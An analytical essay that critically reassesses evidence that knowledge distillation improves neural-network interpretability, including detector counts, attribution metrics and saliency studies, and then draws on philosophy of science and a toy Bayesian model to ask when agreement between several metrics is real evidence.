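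| Training | Objects | Scenes | Parts | Materials | Textures | Colours | Total | Unique | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 146 | 41 | 22 | 6 | 60 | 0 | 275 | 162 | 69.94 |
| Label smoothing | 107 | 45 | 11 | 4 | 51 | 0 | 219 | 153 | 70.13 |
| Ordinary distillation | 155 | 74 | 15 | 2 | 65 | 1 | 312 | 166 | 70.80 |
| Attention transfer | 163 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 54 | 0 | 287 | 158 | 70.52 |
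| Factor transfer | 162 | 32 | 33 | 11 | 65 | 1 | 304 | 172 | 71.40 |
| CRD | 156 | 34 | 26 | 9 | 57 | 1 | 283 | 156 | 70.68 |
| SSKD | 162 | 63 | 15 | 3 | 66 | 1 | 310 | 164 | 70.09 |
| Self-distillation | 173 | 46 | 22 | 6 | 69 | 0 | 316 | 169 | 70.63 |

Ordinary distillation added 37 detectors (13%) and raised accuracy by 0.86 points. Label smoothing also raised accuracy slightly but removed 56 detectors. The other kinds of distillation all added detectors, from 8 for CRD to 41 for self-distillation.

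Han and colleagues do not report how much the three runs differed, so it is hard to tell how small a difference is real. Their label-smoothed network gives a hint because it appears in two tables, with 153 unique detectors and 70.13% accuracy in one and 150 detectors and 70.01% accuracy in the other. A gap of 37 detectors is probably not noise, but CRD's gap of 8 might be.

### The explanation from class similarity

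Han and colleagues attribute the gain to class-similarity information, or what the teacher's probabilities show about which classes resemble each other. Given a picture of a Border Collie, the teacher also assigns some probability to German shepherds and other dogs, and a picture of a German shepherd produces a similar pattern. The student therefore has to give similar outputs for many different dogs, which Han and colleagues think teaches it the features dogs share, such as ears, torso and tail. Units that respond to all of these features are active over more of the dog, so their masks overlap more with the region labelled "dog" and more of them pass the IoU cut-off.

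On this account, label smoothing should reduce interpretability. It raises the probabilities of "seatbelt" and "valley" as much as those of other dog breeds, so the network learns to respond to things that have nothing to do with the dog. Han and colleagues show activation maps of each network's best dog detector. The distilled network's maps cover most of the animal, while the label-smoothed network's look scattered.

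To check that the information reaches the distilled network, they sorted ImageNet's classes into categories such as "dog" and measured the entropy of each network's outputs within the correct class's category. Higher entropy means a network spreads its output more evenly over similar classes. The distilled network scored 2.904, the network trained from scratch 2.899 and the label-smoothed network 2.604. Label smoothing clearly lowered the entropy, but distillation raised it by only 0.2%.

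This test also used a different distilled network from the one in the main comparison. Han and colleagues trained it at temperature 1, a setting at which they found only 277 detectors, two more than in the scratch model. So they showed that class similarity transfers in a kind of network that had gained almost no detectors. The explanation could still be right, since a little class similarity may have only a small effect, but whether the two measurements are linked remains an open question.

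Two experiments that vary the amount of class-similarity information support the explanation better. Earlier work had found that a teacher trained with label smoothing passes on more of this information at higher temperatures. Han and colleagues trained students from such a teacher at temperatures of 1, 2 and 4, and the number of detectors rose with each increase while accuracy fell. They also added the teacher's output probabilities to attention transfer, factor transfer, CRD and SSKD, and the number of detectors rose in all four cases. The explanation predicts both results, but a higher temperature also flattens the targets, and flatter targets may add detectors for a different reason.

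### Most of the new detectors are scene detectors

In Han and colleagues' figures, ordinary distillation added 33 scene detectors, 9 object detectors, 5 texture detectors and 1 colour detector, and lost 7 part detectors and 4 material detectors, for a net gain of 37. The largest increase was therefore in scene detectors, which contradicts their statement that distillation increased object detectors in particular.

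A scene detector need not be active in any particular part of the picture, so extra scene detectors are weak evidence that a network concentrates on objects. Han and colleagues suggest that the distilled network has more of them because its activations cover a wider area of the object, including some of the background. But they attribute the slight rise under label smoothing, from 41 to 45, to activations that have scattered away from the object. They thus treat an increase in scene detectors as a side effect of better coverage under distillation but as a sign of lost focus under label smoothing.

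Their appendix suggests another reading, which is that the number of scene detectors jumps when the targets are both very soft and heavily weighted. They trained distilled networks at twelve combinations of loss weight (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9) and temperature (1, 4, 8 or 16). The six networks with a weight of at least 0.5 and a temperature of at least 4 had 61 to 78 scene detectors. The other six had 40 to 48, close to the 41 in the model trained from scratch.

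Class similarity doesn't seem necessary for this jump. Han and colleagues tried label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.5$, which pulls the network much harder towards the uniform distribution. They found 81 scene detectors, the most in any ResNet-18 they report. The total rose from 219 with milder smoothing to 255, and scene detectors account for the whole increase. If the loss of class similarity were all that mattered, stronger smoothing should have lowered the total further.

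Without scene detectors, the model trained with ordinary distillation has 238 detectors, only 4 more than the scratch model. The other kinds of distillation keep leads of 13 to 38, mostly because they added detectors for objects, parts or textures. Factor transfer, for example, gained 16 object detectors and 11 part detectors and lost 9 scene detectors. Label smoothing is far behind, with 174 detectors. These other kinds of distillation are therefore better evidence that distillation adds detectors than the main comparison between ordinary distillation and the scratch model.

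The number of unique detectors hardly changed, whichever of the two definitions Han and colleagues used. It rose from 162 to 166 under ordinary distillation and fell to 158 under attention transfer and 156 under CRD. Han and colleagues treat this number as a measure of disentanglement, the degree to which a network represents different concepts in different units. On that measure, their main comparison shows little or no improvement.

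### Thresholds, temperatures and architectures

The distilled model had more detectors in total than the model trained from scratch at every activation threshold and IoU cut-off that Han and colleagues tried. In the third of the network's four blocks of layers, they found 52 detectors after distillation and 37 without it. The two earlier blocks had ten or fewer in every network, too few to compare.

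Changing the training settings gave a similar result. All twelve combinations of weight and temperature produced more detectors than the scratch model's 275, ranging from 277 to 343, and higher temperatures mostly produced more. The counts of object detectors and unique detectors were less consistent. At weight 0.9 and temperature 4, the total rose to 298, but there were 137 object detectors, nine fewer than in the scratch model. Three of the twelve combinations produced fewer unique detectors than the scratch model.

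The size of the headline gain depends on which combination of weight and temperature is reported. Han and colleagues say that they report the setting with the highest test accuracy. In their tables, that setting is weight 0.5 and temperature 1, which has an accuracy of 71.17% and 277 detectors, a gain of two instead of 37. The statement may be a slip, since the main setting lies in the middle of the range and other settings gave larger gains. Still, someone who distils a model and chooses the most accurate setting should not expect many more detectors.

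The gains on other architectures are larger:

| Student | Teacher | Total, scratch | Total, distilled | Unique, scratch | Unique, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | 267 | 329 | 161 | 185 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 1,008 | 1,196 | 602 | 685 |
| MobileNet v2 | ResNet-34 | 348 | 655 | 244 | 351 |
| MobileNet v2 | MobileNet v2 | 348 | 694 | 244 | 393 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | EfficientNet-B2 | 129 | 882 | 96 | 469 |

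Here the number of unique detectors also rises, by 14% or more, so the flat result for ResNet-18 may not be typical. But EfficientNet-B2's nearly sevenfold increase from copying a teacher of the same architecture is so far out of line with the rest that one suspects the two networks did not train equally well. Han and colleagues do not report these networks' accuracies, which would have helped to settle the question.

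### The other measures

All of these checks use the same definition of interpretability. Han and colleagues then changed the definition, but they also changed the networks, the data and usually the distillation settings.

| Measure | Teacher | Student | Images or text | Weight | Temperature | Scratch | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-band recall | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | Synthetic cells | 0.5 | 4 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
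| Five-band precision | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | Synthetic cells | 0.5 | 4 | 0.301 | 0.355 |
| Five-band false positive rate (lower is better) | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | Synthetic cells | 0.5 | 4 | 0.191 | 0.187 |
| DiffROAR | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.39 | 4.39 |
| DiffROAR | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| DiffROAR | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 4 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
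| Agreement with word labels (AUROC) | 12-layer BERT | 3-layer BERT | Film reviews | 0.5 | 4 | 0.689 | 0.720 |

For the five-band scores, Han and colleagues generated 8,000 cartoon cells of Tjoa and Guan's design. They trained both networks for only four epochs, because the task is easy and longer training leads to overfitting. With distillation, recall and precision improved noticeably, while the false positive rate barely changed. The distilled network still did better when they merged the three regions of the correct heatmap into two, in either of the possible ways. In their example images, the gradients of the network trained from scratch highlight the body of the cell more than its distinguishing feature, and the distilled network's gradients do the reverse. The synthetic classes form families of similar cells, as they point out, so a teacher network has a lot of class similarity to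 pass on.

The DiffROAR gains range from 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100 to 4.0 on handwritten digits. Each figure averages 90 scores, because Han and colleagues tested nine fractions of pixels from each of ten starting points. They repeated this test more than the detector counts but again report no spread, so it is hard to know whether the 0.2-point gain is more than chance variation. The averages may also hide failures among the highest-ranked pixels.

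Han and colleagues compare loss gradients only through pictures. They judge that the distilled network's gradients follow object edges more closely, but do not say how they chose the examples.

The text experiment uses BERT, a language model, to sort film reviews into four grades from very negative to very positive. Integrated Gradients scores each word's importance by adding up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. A word's score has the right sign if a word that people labelled positive pushes the model towards a positive verdict, or a word they labelled negative pushes it towards a negative one. The proportion of words with the right sign rose from 67.7% to 72.2% with distillation. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive word scores above a randomly chosen negative one, rose from 0.689 to 0.720, and from 0.670 to 0.793 with six-layer students. These results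 cover only the reviews that each model classified correctly, which was 51.6% for the three-layer student and 48.4% for the model trained from scratch, so the two models' scores may come from somewhat different reviews.

The results all point the same way, and the range of data sets makes it less likely that the finding is specific to ImageNet. But the different measures were never applied to the same pair of networks. No network, including the one with 312 detectors, has both a detector count and a DiffROAR score. These results therefore don't show whether a distilled network that looks better under one definition of interpretability also looks better under the others.

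The claim is better supported than the explanation that class similarity causes the improvement. Han and colleagues base that explanation mainly on the contrast between distillation and label smoothing, but they scored label smoothing only by counting detectors. If label-smoothed networks also improved on five-band scores or DiffROAR, class similarity could hardly explain the improvement on those metrics.

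### An earlier count of concepts without names

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, had already reported that distilled networks learn more visual concepts. Their concepts have no names, and their method needs no concept labels. They measure how much each part of an image can vary before a layer's features change. If they can add noise with a large standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to pixel $i$ and still get nearly the same features, the layer has discarded most of the information in that pixel. The entropy of the noise expresses this as a number:

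$$H_i = \log \sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e)$$

A low $H_i$ means that the layer depends on the pixel. Cheng and colleagues take the average entropy of the background, $\bar{H}$, and count a small patch of the image as a visual concept if its entropy is lower than $\bar{H}$ by more than a fixed margin. They then compute the share of these concepts that lie on the object:

$$\lambda = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_{\text{object}}}{N_{\text{object}} + N_{\text{background}}}\right]$$

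A higher $\lambda$ means the network relies more on the object and less on its surroundings. This is close to what Han and colleagues mean by an object-centric network, and measuring $\lambda$ involves neither Broden nor saliency maps.

On photographs of birds, a distilled VGG-16, an older image classifier, had 43.8 concepts on the bird and 8.7 on the background. The same architecture trained without a teacher had 22.5 and 11.3. $\lambda$ was 0.84 with distillation and 0.68 without. Much of that gain probably comes from extra data, because the teacher had trained on ImageNet before it saw the birds, while the comparison network had trained only on the birds. In a separate test where the teacher had not trained on ImageNet, the student had 29.6 concepts on the bird, so the gain was 7 concepts instead of 21. Cheng and colleagues also report exceptions, such as ResNet-152 on the same photographs,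 where the distilled network had slightly fewer concepts on the bird than the comparison network in all three layers they examined.

The students in this study copied the teacher's features, not its output probabilities. In the extended version, *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) say that their account mainly concerns this kind of distillation. They think output probabilities reveal very little about how the teacher encodes detailed features and mostly shift the student's training towards easy examples, but Han and colleagues think the outputs contain more information about class similarity than the features do. So the study supports a link between distillation and attention to objects, mostly for methods like attention transfer and factor transfer, but it gives no support to the class-similarity explanation.

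### Scores against object masks

In a preprint from September 2026, Czufarow and Babin asked whether distillation preserves a network's ability to locate objects. They distilled ResNet-152 into ResNet-34 on ImageNet and tested the student on photographs from VOC2012, in which people have outlined the objects.

They used two saliency methods. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap by weighting each activation map of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the class score depends on it, then adding the weighted maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap by a gradient that passes only positive signals back to the pixels, which gives much finer detail. They scored both kinds of map against the object masks by relevance mass accuracy (Mass) and relevance rank accuracy (Rank).

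Czufarow and Babin do not cite Han and colleagues, but four of their five settings, including the one for the main result, also appear in Han and colleagues' sweep. The table compares the two sets of results. Percentages are changes from the undistilled ResNet-34. The scratch model for the detector counts had 275 detectors, 146 of them for objects.

| Weight | Temperature | Total detectors | Object detectors | Grad-CAM Mass | Grad-CAM Rank | Guided Mass | Guided Rank |
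|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 277 | 150 | +5.9% | −0.9% | −8.6% | +5.3% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 292 | 146 | +4.0% | +0.3% | −8.0% | +4.6% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 312 | 155 | −10.2% | −6.9% | −10.8% | −15.9% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 298 | 137 | −16.2% | −26.8% | −20.5% | −22.3% |

At the main setting (weight 0.5, temperature 4), all four attribution scores fell, by 6.9 to 15.9%. At weight 0.9 they fell further, although the distilled model had 23 more detectors than the scratch model. These two settings added the most detectors, and they were the only ones at which every attribution score fell. Guided Grad-CAM Mass fell at all five settings, including the one with weight 0.5 and temperature 10.

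Both results could arise if very soft targets make a network's activations spread into the background, because more units would then pass as scene detectors and less of the relevance would fall inside the object's outline. This explanation fits the jump in scene detectors at the same two settings, and the remark by Han and colleagues that the distilled network's activations take in some background. At weight 0.9 the number of object detectors also fell, so at that setting the attribution scores agree with the most comparable part of the count. Neither study tests this explanation, and the results being compared come from different students, teachers and training schedules.

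Czufarow and Babin conclude that the loss weight matters much more than the temperature, because results differed little between temperatures 4 and 10. But between temperatures 1 and 4, at the same weight, Guided Grad-CAM Rank went from 5.3% above the baseline to 15.9% below it, so temperature matters a good deal at the lower end.

Czufarow and Babin's study has serious limits. Their students started from weights already trained on ImageNet and then had 15 epochs of distillation at a low learning rate, whereas Han and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs. The baseline appears to be the pretrained network without further training. The study has no control trained for 15 more epochs on ordinary labels, so some of the change may come from the extra training rather than the teacher. Czufarow and Babin report no repeated runs or error bars, and they acknowledge that they rely on gradient-based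 saliency methods.

The Grad-CAM scores are also surprisingly low. A Mass score of 0.09 means 9% of the relevance falls inside the object's outline. A heatmap spread evenly over the picture would score the share of the picture that the object covers, which is more than 9% in many photographs. Czufarow and Babin do not give that share, so readers can't check whether the maps locate the objects at all.

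A discrepancy between two of the paper's tables is more damaging. The undistilled ResNet-34 has a Grad-CAM Mass of 0.0915 in the table of settings but 0.063 in the table of twelve teacher-student pairs, although its accuracy is the same in both. The ResNet-34 distilled from ResNet-152 scores about 0.082 in the first table and 0.083 in the second. Distillation therefore appears to lower the score by 10.2% in one table and raise it by 31.7% in the other, and the paper does not explain why. We can't tell from this whether distillation raises or lowers the coarse Grad-CAM score for ResNet-34. Both Guided Grad-CAM scores fall with either baseline.

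Even the loss of fine detail did not occur in every student. With EfficientNet-B0, the Guided Grad-CAM scores rose by 20 to 33% while Grad-CAM Mass fell, the reverse of the ResNet-34 pattern in the same table. A small vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, improved on most scores when its teacher was convolutional. When its teacher was a large transformer, its four scores nearly matched the teacher's, and its Guided Grad-CAM Mass dropped by more than half. This last case suggests that distillation can transfer a teacher's weaknesses in attribution as well as its strengths.

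Results from other attribution studies are also mixed. *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024) found that distilled networks' Grad-CAM maps focused better on the object than those of equivalent networks trained without a teacher, with higher relevance scores in every layer. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) found that students trained by ordinary distillation mirror their teacher's explanations less closely than students also trained to match those explanations. The effect of distillation on a student's saliency maps may therefore depend on how good the teacher's maps are and how closely the training method makes the student reproduce them.

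### How much of the claim survives

In their student blog post *Knowledge Distillation*, Chen and Calvet (2025) accept the agreement among the measures without questioning it and call the result "robust to different definitions of interpretability". They reran part of the published code, but this was not a replication because they dissected only a distilled ResNet-18, on a subset of the images, without a model trained from scratch for comparison.

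The narrow claim that distilled networks have more concept detectors than models of the same architecture trained from scratch has good support. It held for every threshold, temperature, loss weight and architecture that Han and colleagues tried, although no other group appears to have repeated the comparison. For ordinary distillation of ResNet-18 at the main setting, the increase was mostly in scene detectors.

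The broad claim that distillation makes networks more interpretable under any definition has moderate support at best. The five-band and text results are fairly clear, the DiffROAR gains range from negligible to substantial, and the loss gradients add little because they are shown only as pictures. Czufarow and Babin's results are too fragile to overturn this evidence, but they make it unsafe to assume that a distilled network with more concept detectors will also have saliency maps that fit the objects better, especially when the teacher's softened probabilities dominate the loss.

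## Why does agreement between different metrics count as evidence?

All the measures Han and colleagues used favoured the distilled network. This agreement supports their claim that distillation improved interpretability only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. Metrics that would have agreed either way add almost no evidence, however many there are. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers of science have each studied when agreement between methods is informative, and much of what they found applies to interpretability.

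### Different ways of going wrong

Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) describes a long scientific tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on the same object or result. Corfield's *Mathematical Robustness* (2008) quotes Wimsatt's later definition that things are robust if people can detect, measure or derive them in a variety of independent ways. For instance, the robustness of Jupiter's moons was still open to debate when Galileo let leading astronomers look through his telescope.

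Suppose each of $n$ methods has a probability $p_0$ of misleading us, and they fail independently. They can agree on a wrong result only if all $n$ fail at once, which has a probability of $p_0^n$. With $p_0 = 0.3$ and four methods, that is 0.0081. Wimsatt concludes that adding methods always increases reliability. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If a single flaw makes all four methods fail together, the probability stays at 0.3, the same as for one method.

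Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, made a similar argument about theoretical models. A biologist who simplifies a complicated system can't easily tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications. Levins therefore proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, he calls what they agree on a robust theorem. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins was not proposing a method that guarantees truth.

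Levins's main example is that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they do well across a wide range of conditions. His first model has two distinct environments and his second has a continuous range of them. Both predict broad niches, but both work by finding the best possible population and leave out genetics. He therefore added a third model, with one gene in two variants, and reached the same conclusion.

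He also gives an example of agreement he does not trust. Two models imply that species with a high potential growth rate have smaller average populations. In both models, a high growth rate also makes an oversized population crash faster, which nobody intended when defining the growth rate. Adding a term for outside predation to the simpler model can reverse the result. The two models agreed because they shared a questionable feature, and a third model with the same feature would probably have agreed too.

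### Measuring one trait and not another

Levins compared models, but a multi-metric check compares measurements. The classic account of agreement between measurements comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or because some people describe themselves favorably on any questionnaire.

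Campbell and Fiske want two kinds of evidence for a test's validity. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. To examine both, they recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

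One of their examples uses data from 1934 on schoolchildren. Other pupils rated each child on several traits, and a word-association test supplied a second score for each trait. Part of the matrix looks like this, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

| | Courtesy, peer rating | Honesty, peer rating | Courtesy, association test | Honesty, association test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peer rating | (0.82) | | | |
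| Honesty, peer rating | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, association test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, association test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Convergent validity would require the two scores for each trait to correlate strongly, but they correlate at only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. The peer ratings of courtesy and honesty, however, correlate at 0.74, almost as strongly as their reliabilities allow. A halo effect, in which pupils who like a child give high marks for everything, would produce this pattern. Someone who had only the peer ratings could easily have mistaken their correlation for agreement between two independent signs of good character.

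Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for a matrix of correlations between measures. Correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait should be clearly above zero. They should also be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, and higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern regardless of method. The published tests they examined rarely met all four conditions.

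To apply this to neural networks, one would measure trained networks instead of children. The traits might be interpretability and accuracy, and the methods might use gradients or activation maps. An interpretability metric that merely tracks accuracy lacks discriminant validity and is of little use, since accuracy is easy to measure directly. Label smoothing lowered the count of concept detectors while raising accuracy, so that metric does not merely track accuracy, but Han and colleagues offer no similar evidence for their other metrics. In a linear model, the gradient alignment score of Etmann and colleagues equals adversarial robustness, so there it cannot have discriminant validity against adversarial robustness.

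Campbell and Fiske also treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Reliability is agreement between two measurements of a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measurements by methods as different as possible. Recounting concept detectors with another threshold is close to a test of reliability, while replacing the count with DiffROAR is closer to a test of validity. They consider two clearly distinct methods enough to show convergence. Discriminant validity is harder to establish, because a researcher can only show that a measure differs from measures of the particular traits tested.

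Estimating the correlation between metrics requires many cases, but comparing one distilled network with one scratch model gives only one difference per metric. Du and Nguyen (2023) faced this problem in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, which uses seven measures of how much a language model changes when researchers repeat its training from different random starting points. Three measures give a score for every layer, so Du and Nguyen could correlate them across layers, and all the correlations were above 0.77. The other four give one score for each combination of model and data set, which left too few cases to estimate their correlations directly.

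High correlation did not guarantee validity, even among the first three measures. Du and Nguyen also tested whether each of the seven measures could distinguish groups of training runs that should differ and ignore differences that should not matter. Only SVCCA did not show good validity in these tests, although it was one of the three that had correlated highly.

### Do the methods have to be independent?

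Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, object that the models Levins describes are not independent, because he requires them to share a biological assumption. Once one model has produced a result, we have more reason to expect the same result from another model that shares the assumption. Requiring logical independence would not help, because models with conflicting assumptions are not logically independent. For example, if one model assumes random mating and another assumes that like mates with like, the truth of one assumption implies the falsity of the other.

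Critics also call treating agreement between models as evidence a nonempirical form of confirmation, since the agreement adds no observations of nature. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, replies that a properly stated robust theorem can be confirmed to some degree without direct evidence. The objection is weaker against metrics because running a metric on a trained network produces a new observation, though only about the network and not about whether people understand it.

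The philosopher of science Jacob Stegenga raises a more practical objection. Agreement between methods may be valuable when it occurs, but evidence from many methods often conflicts, and an argument that applies only when everything agrees then gives little guidance. The distillation case fits this description, since Czufarow and Babin's scores against object masks fell at a setting where Han and colleagues had found more concept detectors.

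Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, accepts that the methods in real cases are not independent but thinks their agreement can still be good evidence. He discusses the botanist Robert Brown, who noticed in 1827 that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. Brown first thought this was peculiar to the pollen of one plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. A vital force in living matter might have explained that, so he tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. The physicist Jean Perrin later used such experiments to argue that the motion comes from the fluid itself.

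These experiments had much in common. Two kinds of pollen in the same water under the same light could easily mislead an observer for the same reason, so the condition in Wimsatt's calculation fails. Schupbach argues that each new experiment was useful because it could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. This requires a result that the favoured hypothesis predicts and that the rival explanation predicts will not occur.

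Ruling out a rival hypothesis helps more when the rival was plausible. Suppose that after the earlier results the favoured hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, one rival has 0.4, and everything else has 0.1. A new result that is almost certain under the favoured hypothesis and almost impossible under the rival raises the favoured hypothesis to at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If the rival had only 0.02 and everything else had 0.48, the same result might raise it only to about 0.51.

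That calculation assumes that the hypothesis and the rival cannot both be true. In interpretability they often can, since distillation might make a network easier to understand and also smooth its gradients. Schupbach allows for this by treating two explanations as competitors if accepting one removes the reason the evidence gave for accepting the other. Ruling out the rival then restores the support the earlier results would otherwise have given the hypothesis.

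On Schupbach's account, changing the threshold addresses only the suspicion that the threshold produced the result. A second gradient-based metric should not reassure someone who suspects that distillation merely tidies up the gradients. Counting concept detectors is a better check, because tidier gradients give no particular reason to expect more units that match a concept such as "dog". Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account has limits when applied to agreement between theoretical models. Metrics run on trained networks are more like Brown's experiments, so the account fits them more naturally.

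### A toy calculation

This example uses made-up probabilities to show how much a shared cause can matter. A researcher compares a treated network with an untreated one. Each metric scores the treated network as more interpretable with probability 0.8 if the treatment improves interpretability, and with probability 0.3 if it does not.

The likelihood ratio says how much more probable a result is if the improvement is real than if it is not. For a single favourable metric it is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. If the metrics err independently, the ratios multiply, so for four favourable metrics

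$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^4 \approx 51.$$

With a prior probability of 0.5, the posterior probability is 51/52, or 0.98.

Now add a shared cause. Suppose that with probability 0.2, whether or not the improvement is real, something makes every metric favour the treated network. The rest of the time, the metrics behave as before. The ratio for $k$ favourable metrics becomes

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8^k}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^k}.$$

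| Metrics, all favourable | Ratio, independent | Posterior, independent | Ratio, shared cause | Posterior, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 1.91 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0.88 | 2.62 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.95 | 2.75 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 51 | 0.98 | 2.56 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 135 | 0.99 | 2.29 | 0.70 |
| 10 | about 18,000 | above 0.99 | 1.43 | 0.59 |

Four agreements now give a ratio of about 2.6 instead of 51, which is slightly less than a single metric gave when the metrics were independent. Even if the shared cause has a probability of only 0.05, the ratio for four agreements is 7.6.

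The ratio is also highest at three metrics and then declines, even though the added results are favourable. After four metrics have favoured the treated network, a fifth agreement is slightly more probable if the improvement is not real. In that case, the shared cause is almost certainly responsible for the first four results (97%), and the fifth metric agrees with a probability of 0.98. If the improvement is real, the shared cause is a less likely explanation of those results (38%), and the fifth metric agrees with a probability of only 0.88.

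Partial disagreement can be better evidence than unanimity. If the shared cause moves either all four metrics or none, it is ruled out when three favour the treated network and one does not. The ratio for three out of four is then 5.4, about twice the ratio for four out of four. However, a cause that usually moves most of the metrics could also produce a three-to-one result. Still, a long run of favourable scores with no exceptions is a reason to question whether the metrics could have disagreed.

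The toy example also supports Schupbach's point. Suppose the researcher already has three favourable metrics, all exposed to the shared cause, and adds a fourth. If the fourth is also exposed and agrees, the ratio falls from 2.75 to 2.56. If the fourth agrees and the shared cause cannot affect it, the ratio rises to 7.3 and the posterior to 0.88, higher than any number of further exposed metrics could bring them.

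All of this assumes that the metrics score the same pair of networks. Han and colleagues used different networks for different measures, so an accident in the training of one network cannot affect two measures at once. This does not rule out an effect that distillation has on every network and that raises scores on several metrics.

### How many measures are four measures worth?

The toy treats a shared cause as something that is either present or absent. When metrics are only partly affected by the same errors, a formula for averages is more useful. Suppose that $k$ measures use the same scale, that each has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the error in their average is

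$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)r\bigr).$$

An average of $m$ measures with independent errors would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of measures,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Four measures count as four independent measures if their errors are uncorrelated ($r = 0$), but as only one if their errors are perfectly correlated ($r = 1$). At $r = 0.6$, four measures count as 4/2.8, or about 1.4, independent measures. Ten would count as about 1.6, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Two measures with uncorrelated errors are therefore stronger evidence than any number of measures with $r = 0.6$, which fits Campbell and Fiske's view that two clearly distinct methods are enough for convergence.

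Here $r$ is the correlation between the measures' errors, not between their scores. Scores should correlate if the measures track the same property. For example, suppose that across many networks the true property has a variance of 3 and each measure adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Any two measures then correlate at 0.75, but their errors don't correlate, so four measures count as four independent measures. If instead the networks don't differ in the property and the variance of 3 comes from an error the measures share, the scores still correlate at 0.75, but so do the errors, and four measures count as only 1.2 independent measures.

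If interpretability metrics are compared on only one trait, a high correlation between them might come from the trait or from the method, and the data can't distinguish the two. This is why Campbell and Fiske insist on measuring more than one trait. Using the observed correlation between scores to adjust for shared error would also be a mistake, because it would penalise good measures for agreeing and could miss shared errors that other differences between the measures conceal.

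### Agreement on direction, ranking and size

Metrics can agree about which of two networks is better, about the order of several networks, or about how large the differences are. The first kind of agreement is the easiest to reach. Two unrelated metrics have an even chance of ranking the same one of two networks higher, but only one chance in 40,320 of putting eight networks in the same order.

Levins gives two formulas for the breadth of a species' niche and applies both to ten species of fruit fly in Puerto Rico, using the share of each species' flies found in each of 21 collections. Both formulas rank the same species first and the same species last, and they disagree on the order of only 3 of the 45 pairs. They agree much less on the breadths themselves. For *Drosophila melanogaster*, one gives 14.4 and the other 10.5. Levins says that neither is the "true" measure and recommends reporting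 both.

He was content with this because he mainly wanted qualitative results, which he stated as inequalities, such as whether one kind of environment favours broader niches than another. Many claims about interpretability have the same form. "Distilled networks are more interpretable than scratch models" is a claim about direction, so metrics that agree on direction can support it even if they disagree about everything else. A claim that one kind of distillation is the best for interpretability needs metrics that agree at least on which kind ranks first. Even Han and colleagues' two versions of the detector count disagree on this, because self-distillation has the most detectors in total and factor transfer has the most unique ones.

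Agreement on the size of the gains is hard to define here because 37 detectors, 0.076 in recall and one percentage point in DiffROAR have no common unit. Dividing each gain by its typical variation between training runs would put them on a comparable scale, but Han and colleagues do not report that variation. The metrics, which define interpretability differently, therefore agree only on the direction of the change.

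### Is there one construct to agree about?

The argument so far has assumed that the metrics are all meant to measure the same property. But when two measures fail to converge, Campbell and Fiske say, it may be that neither is adequate, that only one is, or that the trait is not a single thing and the two tests measure different things. The last is a serious possibility here because Lipton lists several separate properties that are all called "interpretability".

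*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) compares measurement by trained models with measurement by physical instruments. Thermometers may work by thermal expansion, electrical resistance or infrared radiation, but they count as measuring one quantity because they agree, apart from calibration and noise. If two thermometers disagree in a way that depends on the temperature, at least one is not reliably measuring it. This standard applies only to procedures aimed at the same target, since a thermometer measuring a surface and one measuring the air around it can disagree without either being at fault.

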